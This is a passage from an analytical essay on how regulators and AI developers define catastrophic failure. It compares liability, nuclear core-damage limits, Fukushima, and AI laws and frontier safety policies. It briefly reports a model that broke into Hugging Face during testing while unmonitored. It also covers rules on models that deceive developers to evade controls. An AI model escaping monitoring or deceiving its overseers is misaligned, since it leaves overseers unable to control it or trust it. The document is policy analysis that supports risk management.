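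Governments could instead require a developer to hold enough assets of its own to pay for the worst case. Shavell warns that this would shut out companies that could pay only for the expected harm. No company could meet a requirement of $1,000 billion. A smaller fund may still be worth having. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that New Jersey's settlement with the DuPont companies includes a $475 million reserve in case any of them goes bankrupt. The state had reason to worry because DuPont had moved its PFOA business into a new company, Chemours, in 2015. New Jersey claimed in its lawsuit that DuPont did so to avoid responsibility.

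If the money from the company, its insurers and any reserve runs out, the victims or taxpayers bear the remaining losses, as Japanese taxpayers helped to do after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

### Proof and delay

All of this assumes that victims can prove who hurt them. The people who drank PFOA needed an unusually large health study and a scientific panel that finished in 2012, 28 years after DuPont found the chemical in their water. Even then, the panel could only link PFOA to certain diseases across the community as a whole, and each patient still had to bring a case. If someone uses an AI model to help make a weapon, the victims might have to prove that the model contributed something the attacker couldn't have found in a textbook. The developer may hold the only records of the conversation, and if the attacker ran a stolen or downloaded copy, there may be no records.

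In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a careless company's AI had caused the harm. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and gives claimants some help with proof. It should make claims for injury or damaged property easier, though it was written for product defects and fits deliberate misuse less well.

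Delay is easier to fix, at least in principle. Shapira and Zingales want to redesign the rules on interest that builds up before a judgment. If a $100 million debt from 1984 had grown at 9.8% a year, DuPont would have owed about $2.2 billion by 2017 and gained nothing by waiting. They also propose rewarding employees who expose pollution, because heavier penalties alone give a company more reason to hide it. Both ideas could apply to AI, but a developer that expects to be either dominant or bankrupt in three years may not care what it would owe in ten, at any interest rate.

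### Acting before the harm

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, the risk that developers impose on others. Liability also has a practical advantage over detailed rules, which require regulators to know which precautions work. A developer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to find out for itself.

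That advantage is real for harms that a developer can pay for and a court can trace, but it is much weaker for the worst harms. A court can't hear a case after human extinction, and after a smaller catastrophe the company might be bankrupt, or a government might depend on it too heavily to let it fail.

A licence can work where damages fail, because a regulator can close a company for skipping the safety work without waiting for harm. Closure, like damages or fines under AI laws, can't cost the owners more than the company is worth, but it may be far more likely than a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the developer would spend the $2 billion if refusing brought even a 4% chance of losing its $50 billion business. Shavell also mentions prison, which could deter executives who have little of their own money at stake.

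The 4% has to be believable, though, and DuPont's record is discouraging. West Virginia's environmental regulator fined DuPont $200,000 in 1997, and the official who signed the state's first agreement with the company later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry out the agreement. The regulator would also have to recognise dangerous conduct before anyone was hurt, so it would have to decide in advance which events inside the company were serious enough to justify closing it.

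## Nuclear safety: failure as core damage and radioactive release

Nuclear regulators decided decades ago which events inside a plant are serious enough to act on before anyone outside is hurt. The main two are damage to the reactor core and a large, early release of radioactivity. Both are intermediate endpoints. Engineers at the plant can work out what would cause them, and a regulator can estimate, at least roughly, how likely they are to kill people living nearby.

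In the United States, the nuclear regulator itself analysed how a release from a plant leads to public harm, and turned the result into limits on events at the plant. This answers the objection that public harm lies too far from the operator to analyse. An operator can't easily work backward from a cancer death in a town eight miles away, because that death depends on the wind that day, how fast the police cleared the roads, and decades of the victim's later life.

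### From deaths to core damage

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began setting safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted. Its 1986 policy statement, which remains in effect according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), includes two numerical health goals. For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

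White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, retraces how the NRC's staff got from these goals to limits on the plant. They used a simple relation:

> risk to a neighbour = frequency of the event × chance that the event kills that neighbour

The staff divided the goal by the chance that the worst release of each kind would kill someone nearby. That chance came from a detailed study of one plant, Surry in Virginia.

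| | Prompt death | Later death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Health goal, per person per year | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Chance of death in the worst release | 3% | 0.4% |
| Frequency that just meets the goal, per reactor per year | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Limit after rounding down | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Event the limit applies to | Large early release | Core damage |

A release counts as early if it happens before people living nearby can evacuate. For the cancer column, the staff assumed that the containment, the thick shell around the reactor, always fails once the core is damaged. This assumption is very pessimistic, since the containment at Three Mile Island held.

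White points out that the limits rest on data from a single plant and treat one worst-case release as if it accounted for all the risk. Both shortcuts could mislead, but the margin for error is large. The Surry study's estimates of the risk of prompt death total about 1 in 60 million a year, roughly 3% of what the goal allows. How reliable that margin is depends on how complete the study's list of possible accidents is.

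The NRC uses the two limits as benchmarks, not as licensing requirements. A plant that exceeds one of them can still propose changes to its equipment or procedures, but NRC staff expect those changes not to increase the risk. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so if each just met the core damage limit, the country would have about one core damage accident a century.

### Why the analysis stops at the plant

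A full analysis has three levels: what could damage the core, what would then escape, and where it would go and whom it would harm. Stopping before the third level saves a lot of work. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, notes that checking a plant directly against the health goals takes more resources than checking it against the limits on core damage and early release.

Deciding exactly where to stop was still hard. In 1986 the NRC also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define the term. Its staff spent several years trying to define it, then gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The large early release, an idea from EPRI, later replaced the large release.

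Core damage also appeals to regulators because the plant's owner wants to avoid it too. Chauncey Starr of EPRI argued in 1981 that protecting the investment in a plant may often require more safety than protecting the public does. But he accepted that the NRC would have to set the requirements for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as the containment. The reactor is already ruined by the time a containment is needed, so an owner who started from the loss of the reactor would have no reason to build one.

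Core damage isn't a useful endpoint for some new designs, such as certain molten-salt reactors, whose fuel is already liquid. The NRC's staff wanted to make applicants for new reactors meet the health goals directly, but the commissioners refused. Under the rule the agency issued in 2026, applicants must instead show safety through risk measures "acceptable to the NRC", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The agency proposed wider changes to licensing and oversight that July (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). In August it published draft guidance on the risk measures, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

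This gives applicants some of the freedom that British banks have to define their own failure, except that the NRC has to accept the definition before anyone can rely on it.

### A small fault tree

Engineers look for the causes of core damage with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted "top event" and splits it into the faults that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Faults under an AND gate must all happen to cause the event above them, while any one fault under an OR gate is enough.

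Take an invented reactor that shuts down once a year. Its fuel keeps giving off heat after the shutdown, so something has to keep pumping water over it. The plant has a steam-driven pump and an electric pump, and the electric pump can run on power from the grid or from either of two diesel generators. The tree is then:

> core damage = steam pump fails AND (electric pump breaks OR (grid fails AND diesel 1 fails AND diesel 2 fails))

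Suppose that at each shutdown the steam pump has a 1% chance of failing, the electric pump 0.1%, the grid 2%, and each diesel 5%. The next step is to find the tree's two minimal cut sets. Each is a combination of faults that is just enough to damage the core, so fixing any one fault would save it.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam pump, electric pump | 0.01 × 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |
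| Steam pump, grid, both diesels | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 1 in 2 million |

A reverse stress test would find the first row. A fault tree also gives the total frequency of core damage, here about 1 in 95,000 a year, which is well within the NRC's limit.

But multiplying the chances is valid only if the faults are independent. Suppose both pumps and both diesels are in the same basement, which floods once every 1,000 years on average. The flood disables all of them, so it is a minimal cut set on its own. The chance of core damage is now about 1 in 1,000 a year, nearly 100 times the earlier estimate and 10 times the limit. A third diesel would have reduced the second row to 1 in 40 million, but if it were in the basement too, the danger from the flood would be the same.

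An engineer can add a flood to the tree easily enough, once somebody has thought of it and believes it could happen.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami around 14 metres high hit the plant, which was prepared for about 6 metres. Seawater flooded most of the generators, along with switchboards and some of the batteries. Three reactors melted down over the next few days, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Reactors 5 and 6 avoided meltdown largely because one air-cooled generator stayed dry.

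In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked for more research before building any defences. If they had started from core damage, they would have had to look for anything that could disable all the generators at once, and a flooded basement is one of the most obvious causes. They might still have judged the tsunami too improbable to act on.

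The Fukushima accident also gives some reason to distrust calculated frequencies. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the NRC's limit. Chernobyl's design was unusually dangerous, and the three at Fukushima had a single cause, so this rate somewhat overstates the risk at an average plant. But a calculation that assumes faults are independent would miss a single cause that destroys three reactors.

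### What became of TEPCO

Japanese law made TEPCO liable without limit for the damage from the Fukushima accident, but in practice the company could not pay the full amount. The law had required it to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for the site, and by 2023 the government's estimate of the total cost had reached ¥23.4 trillion. A state-backed fund advanced the money for compensation. In 2012 the government put ¥1 trillion into the company and took a majority of the voting rights.

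TEPCO's shares lost around 90% of their value, but the company never went bankrupt. It still supplies electricity to the Tokyo area, its shares still trade, and in January 2026 it restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, which they could not have paid, and a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

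As with BP's oil spill, a test that started from bankruptcy could have missed the accident. In this case, the company could have correctly assumed that the government would step in to prevent bankruptcy. A test that started from a loss of market confidence would have caught the accident, as would one that applied the European Central Bank's rule that banks may not count on a new government rescue.

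### What European operators had to assume

Within months of the accident, European regulators agreed on stress tests for nuclear plants. The tests covered every EU country with nuclear plants, as well as Switzerland and Ukraine. Part of the exercise was effectively a reverse stress test, though it wasn't called one. Operators had to estimate how severe an earthquake would have to be before serious fuel damage became unavoidable, and they looked for the limits of their flood defences in a similar way.

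They also had to assume that their defences failed one after another, however unlikely that was. In one scenario, the plant lost grid power, then its ordinary backup generators, then any others. In another, it lost its main source of cooling water, such as the sea or a river. In a third, it lost power and cooling water together. At each stage, the operator worked out how long the staff would have before the fuel was damaged and what they could do in that time.

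The regulators were especially interested in cliff-edge effects, where a slightly worse condition leads to a far worse result. If a plant's batteries last eight hours, a seven-hour power cut may do no harm and a nine-hour one may melt the core. An ordinary stress test with a seven-hour power cut would not reveal this danger. Similarly, a flood wall keeps out water that stays 10 centimetres below its top, but water 10 centimetres above the top may reach the generators. Operators had to find these thresholds and say how they could raise them, for example with portable generators.

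The European Commission reported the results in October 2012. No plant had to close, but nearly all needed improvements, at an estimated total cost of €10 billion to €25 billion. Of 145 reactors checked, 54 fell short of current standards for calculating earthquake risk and 62 for calculating flood risk. At 81 reactors, emergency equipment was not stored where it would survive widespread devastation. At four, staff would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions if the reactor lost all power or its main source of cooling.

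These findings are useful, and getting them didn't require knowing the probability of a total power cut. But the tests left out evacuation and the other work of off-site emergency services, although 111 of the EU's reactors were at plants with more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. An operator can't plan an evacuation, so someone else has to test that part.

### Harm that the health goals leave out

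Very little of the harm from Fukushima would count under the American health goals, which cover deaths from radiation. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, and a UN scientific committee doesn't expect a detectable rise in cancer among the public. The main harm was the loss of homes, land and livelihoods. Officials also attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and other disruption after the disaster, but these would not count as radiation deaths.

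The NRC had known about part of this gap for years. Its staff wrote in 1997 that there was no goal for land contamination, even though Chernobyl had shown how much it could matter to society. In 2000 they suggested adding a general statement about the environment, but the commissioners declined to revise the policy. After Fukushima, the staff offered to explore a separate policy on property damage outside the plant. The NRC recounts that in 2013 the commissioners chose instead to update their guidance on costs and benefits, and said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as public health.

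The goals also limit the risk to an individual neighbour, so a plant near a million people faces the same limits as one near a thousand.

For an accident like Fukushima, the limit on core damage works better than the goals it stands in for, because it applies whether the result is cancer or an empty town. The early release limit helps less, because it doesn't count a release that begins after nearby residents have evacuated, however much land it ruins. Japan's regulator has since adopted an interim limit of 100 terabecquerels on releases of caesium-137, which can keep land off-limits for decades. Fukushima released very roughly 100 times that amount.

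### Would this work for AI?

Core damage works as an endpoint for two reasons. Nearly all of a reactor's dangerous material is in its fuel, so a disaster generally has to damage the fuel first. (Used fuel in storage pools can also cause a disaster, which is why the European tests included the pools.) Regulators also had a usable estimate of how core damage would affect the neighbours. In a paper that came out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and Raman question whether either condition holds for advanced AI. They argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear system fails, but can't do this for an AI system that performs all kinds of tasks in open-ended settings.

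The theft of a model's weights could serve as an intermediate endpoint. It is a definite event inside the company, and a developer could draw a decent fault tree for it, with branches such as a bribed employee or a stolen password combined with a broken alarm. The difficulty is estimating how often a theft would lead to catastrophe. A government that wanted to keep the risk of a catastrophe from stolen weights below 1 in a million a year would need that estimate to set a limit on theft, as the NRC's staff did for core damage.

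| Share of thefts that lead to catastrophe | Limit on theft, per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in a million |

Nobody knows which row is right. The NRC's staff were also uncertain, so they assumed that the containment would always fail. This worked because plants could meet the resulting limit. The equivalent assumption here is the last row, but no company could show that a foreign intelligence service had only a one-in-a-million chance of stealing its model. The right row would also depend on who the thief was and whether a similar model was already free to download, so it could change within months. An AI disaster also doesn't require theft, because people can misuse a model through the developer's ordinary service.

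Another candidate is a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, which is close to what developers' capability thresholds are meant to identify. It covers more kinds of disaster than theft does, but it is much harder to recognise. Instruments can detect a damaged core. Tests of an AI model can show that an ability exists, but Jackson and colleagues stress that they don't measure how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Both depend on the attackers and their targets' defences. Even "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone making a biological weapon, has no agreed number.

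Most current models of AI risk also treat the steps of an attack as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack needs both steps and each has a 10% chance of working, the attack succeeds 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same underlying ability decides both. General ability is a shared cause, like the flood in the basement. Modelling all these links quickly becomes unwieldy, since ten quantities have 45 pairs that might be related.

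There is also little to check the estimates against. Nuclear engineers had thousands of reactor-years of experience and still seem to have been too optimistic. The AI catastrophes that researchers worry about haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds no stable scientific consensus to build on. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model with experiments, such as trials that measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI model's help. Such trials could narrow the estimates for some of the steps between a dangerous ability and the harm, but far from all of them.

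For Surry, the NRC's staff chose the worst release and rounded down, so most of their shortcuts made the limits stricter. Errors in estimates of AI risk may instead make limits too loose, because analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios. The workshop's participants thought many of the resulting estimates were effectively lower bounds.

A developer can still use an intermediate endpoint without knowing any of these probabilities, as the European operators did. It could assume that its access controls have failed, then its alarms, and work out how long a thief would need to copy the weights. If the thief needs 20 minutes and the security team needs an hour to respond, the developer has found a weakness to fix. It would still not know how rare theft has to be for the public to be safe.

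## AI laws and company policies: failure as mass death or economic damage

California and New York laws define an AI catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damaged or lost property. OpenAI's own policy sets the thresholds at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. All of these thresholds measure harm to the public, but developers mostly test whether a model has certain abilities. The link between those abilities and harm on this scale is much looser than the link American nuclear regulators worked out between reactor damage and deaths nearby.

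### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to harm on the scale above. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

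- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government and from information publicly available in much the same form from sources other than this kind of AI model. Losses in share value, which matter most in a bank's reverse stress test, don't count as lost property. Without that exception, a company whose shares dropped after an incident, as CrowdStrike's did, could pass the $1 billion threshold through its own shareholders' losses.

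Under SB 53, a large developer pays at most $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own published safety framework. Causing a catastrophe is not itself a violation, so a developer that followed its framework would owe nothing under SB 53 if 1,000 people died, though the victims might sue under other laws. The maximum penalty for a violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a test that started from the company's ruin would not need to include a breach of this law.

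The Legislature's findings describe developers' voluntary policies as an industry best practice that some companies reported on poorly. The Legislature wanted consistent reporting, which is a more modest goal than deterrence, and it did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. John Bailey defends this approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

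### How the wording changed

An earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm to more than 100 people from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Lawmakers later halved the victim threshold but dropped the words that would have covered a series of smaller attacks. They also removed a requirement for outside audits of developers' compliance with their own policies. A California State Assembly committee had wanted to delay that requirement until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

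New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with a threshold of 100 deaths, in December 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended definition matches California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

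A law's wording on causation probably matters more than the number of deaths. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that under the original New York bill, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Suppose a model gives a terrorist group a 2% chance of killing thousands of people. That risk is foreseeable, and most people would call it material, but nobody would call the deaths a probable consequence. Under the narrower wording, a developer could have ignored most of the catastrophes people worry about, because they are unlikely.

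Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most of these incidents count only once someone has been hurt, so they don't work as intermediate endpoints. The theft of a model's weights, for example, becomes reportable only when it leads to death or bodily injury, which could be months later. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report that even if no harm follows.

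### Europe leaves out the numbers

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the models. The definition sets no minimum death toll or cost.

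Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. It names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. It also lists being hard to reverse as one of the features that can make a risk systemic. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

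The European definition includes slow and scattered harm that the American ones leave out, but it is harder to work backward from. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the Californian and European rules, shows the difficulty. OpenAI sets out three levels of dangerous ability for weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of control. For manipulation, it calls its approach "exploratory" and says monitoring a model after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, since a developer can't easily reproduce an election campaign in a laboratory.

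### OpenAI's two definitions

The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the states' numbers, except that OpenAI refers to 50 "fatalities" where the laws also count serious injuries. Its definition is open-ended, so it may cover those injuries too. But OpenAI (2026) said its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), remained the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. That policy sets a much higher bar, "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says this high bar ensures that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, while its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

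| | People harmed | Money | Irreversibility | Single event or accumulated harm | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York (as amended) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Not considered | Single incident | Developer materially contributes, and the model does one of three listed things |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No number | No number | One feature that can make a risk systemic | Either | Risk comes from the most capable models and can spread widely |
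| OpenAI, for legal compliance | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Not considered | Single incident | Model materially contributes |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy | Not specified | Harm was not possible with the tools of 2021 |

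The threshold rises at least 40-fold, from 50 deaths to thousands. A change that large would normally lead a reverse stress test to a different scenario, because the most plausible way to kill 50 people is rarely the most plausible way to kill 5,000. Yet OpenAI describes the dangerous abilities in nearly the same words in both documents. For biological weapons, the important level in both is a model that gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

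The number of deaths seems to have had little influence on where OpenAI put its thresholds. For a contagious disease, this could be right, because the same help might lead to 50 deaths or 50 million, depending on the germ and on luck. The reasoning is less convincing for cyberattacks, because shutting down one hospital's computers takes much less skill than shutting down a country's power grid.

### Starting from an outcome

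Other developers also used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promised stronger safeguards. The research organisation METR collected the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several companies have since revised their policies, but the 2025 versions set thresholds in two ways.

Meta started from outcomes, including the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. It then described threat scenarios that could lead to them, such as a small group with modest skills learning to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. The last step was to assess how much a model would help with each scenario. Meta promised to stop development if the model would "uniquely enable" any of them and it could not reduce the risk.

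Meta's approach is close to a reverse stress test. It assumed a terrible outcome, worked out what would have to happen first, and then looked at its own product. Like nuclear regulators, it stopped partway, at the spread of a weapon, which comes before any deaths.

Under its policy, Meta looked for scenarios that might be enough to cause a catastrophe, which is the condition *H*(*s*) ≥ *h* in the earlier formula. Unlike a reverse stress test, the method did not rank them by plausibility. One angry expert who needs help with a single step might be more of a danger than a group of novices. If so, a developer with limited time should work on the expert scenario first, but it can't learn that from an unranked list.

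Meta had also limited its outcomes to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological weapons. If its staff had started from mass death, they would also have had to consider a model that escapes human control. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Starting from an ability

Google DeepMind and Anthropic put more emphasis on what a model can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. Google DeepMind identified the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then set each threshold at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

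The two approaches are more alike than they look, since both begin with an account of how people get hurt. They differ in what the developer checks afterwards. Once Google DeepMind had turned a path to harm into a list of abilities, its staff could test for those abilities without reconsidering the path. This makes testing practical, because nobody has to predict what criminals will do. But a good vaccine or a new kind of attacker can change the danger without changing the threshold.

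Lawmakers have encouraged developers to set risk thresholds based on what a model can do. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must define measurable levels of risk in terms of a model's abilities, including at least one level the model has not reached. California requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Regulators can check a model's test results before its release, but they can't check how many deaths it will cause.

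A danger without a good test may never get a threshold. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it can measure the relevant ability. In 2025 it put two abilities, carrying out long tasks without human direction and undermining the model's own safeguards, in a second group that needed more research. It still planned some responses to them, such as requiring extra safeguards once a model had reached a threshold in another area.

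### A threshold in use

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model might be at the "Critical" level, the highest cybersecurity threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. At that level, the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused work on Astra. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest new training run on hold. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

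This counts in favour of capability thresholds. Pausing a flagship product is a real change to the business plan, like those the FSA's rule could require banks to make.

But thresholds work only if the developer measures ability correctly. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. Staff who began by assuming that a model had escaped might have found this weakness, because one of the simplest explanations for an escape is that the company underestimated the model and so didn't monitor it.

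A break-in that injures nobody also falls outside the part of SB 53 on loss of control. The developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the company in the way described earlier, or if the damage was large enough to count as a catastrophe.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major training run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. A developer that couldn't write a convincing one would have to stop. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on the details.

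### Five invented disasters

The next table applies two of the definitions to hypothetical disasters. Each disaster involves a frontier model, and nobody is seriously hurt apart from the people who die.

| Disaster | Catastrophe in California? | "Severe harm" for OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group makes nerve gas with a model's expert help and kills 60 people | Yes | No, too few deaths |
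| A criminal directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, and 3,000 people die | No, a human was in charge | Yes |
| Sixty unconnected poisoners make chemical weapons with a model's expert help, and each kills 40 people | No, each incident is too small | Probably, with 2,400 deaths |
| An AI agent acting alone steals $2 billion, and police recover it all within a week | Yes | No, too little money |
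| A chatbot's bad medical advice kills five people a week for two years | No, the deaths are scattered and the behaviour isn't listed | No, too few deaths |

Most surprisingly, California's definition covers a cyberattack, such as one on the power grid, only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. Even a very deadly attack is excluded if a criminal stays closely involved. The problem is that the definition builds causes into the endpoint. Like the mortgage lender that started from its loans on flats, a developer that starts from California's three kinds of behaviour will miss other causes, including the supervised attack. Limiting the causes does keep the law to dangers that are special to AI, which is presumably why lawmakers did it.

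### Deaths that never add up

The poisoners and the chatbot show what a single-incident rule leaves out. Let *H*ₖ be the number of people killed or seriously injured in incident *k*. California asks whether any one *H*ₖ is above 50. A rule for accumulated harm would ask whether

> *H*₁ + *H*₂ + *H*₃ + ... > 50

over, say, a year. The poisoners' total is 2,400, but their largest single incident is 40. Any developer that used California's definition as its endpoint could leave them out of its test entirely.

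Harm of this kind may already be happening. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots made by companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged users who later died by suicide to harm themselves. Even if the courts agreed and there were hundreds of such deaths, each would be a separate incident, and none would involve the kinds of behaviour on California's list.

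There is still a decent argument for the single-incident rule. If a billion people use a chatbot, millions of them will die each year from unrelated causes. A regulator would probably need a health study, like the one that eventually implicated DuPont, to identify the few deaths the chatbot caused. It is usually easier to connect a chatbot to deaths from one large explosion. The earlier Californian wording offered a compromise, since a "scheme, or course of conduct" would cover one person's repeated attacks without requiring anyone to count every death linked to a product. It would not have covered the sixty poisoners, because they had never met.

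### What a billion dollars leaves out

The victims of the invented theft lost the use of their money for a week, and police recovered all of it. California's definition apparently still counts this as a catastrophe. If an AI agent acting alone destroyed the uninsured homes of 3,000 families, worth $300,000 each, the $900 million in damage would not count as one. Most people would think the second event was far worse. The UK rules on service disruption handle this better because they depend on whether the victims can recover.

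A money threshold gives more weight to rich people's losses. A flood that destroys 500 houses worth $3 million each does $1.5 billion of damage, while one that destroys 100,000 houses worth $5,000 each does $500 million. A threshold for deaths and injuries corrects for this only if people are hurt.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes some account of permanence. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if the harm would be felt immediately or would be inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it. The company took this test partly from Meta. The test helps identify where prevention matters most, since a developer can respond to slow, reversible harm after it begins. But it also covers sudden harm that is easy to repair, and it covers slow harm only if someone realises in time that it will be impossible to fix.

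### Who contributed?

"Materially contribute" is a fairly generous standard for victims, because a developer does not have to be the main cause. But the definition does not specify how large the contribution must be, which could matter a lot when attackers use several models.

If an attacker gets help from three developers' models and any two would have been enough, each developer can truthfully say that the attack would have succeeded without its model. If a court accepted that as proof that a model's contribution was immaterial, none of the three developers would count as having materially contributed to the attack. A sensible court would probably reject the argument, but New York's law leaves room for a dispute because it expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

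Both states have ruled out one version of this excuse. A developer can argue that the same information was available in a library, but not that it was available from another company's AI model, because the exception covers only sources "other than a foundation model". OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has much the same effect. If OpenAI compared each new model with the best ones already on the market, the industry could reach a very dangerous level through a series of small steps, none of which would look dangerous on its own.

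Meta's "uniquely enable" is weaker protection. A model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if a competitor's model would do just as well.

### How outsiders grade the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 developers' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could close much of the gap without new science.

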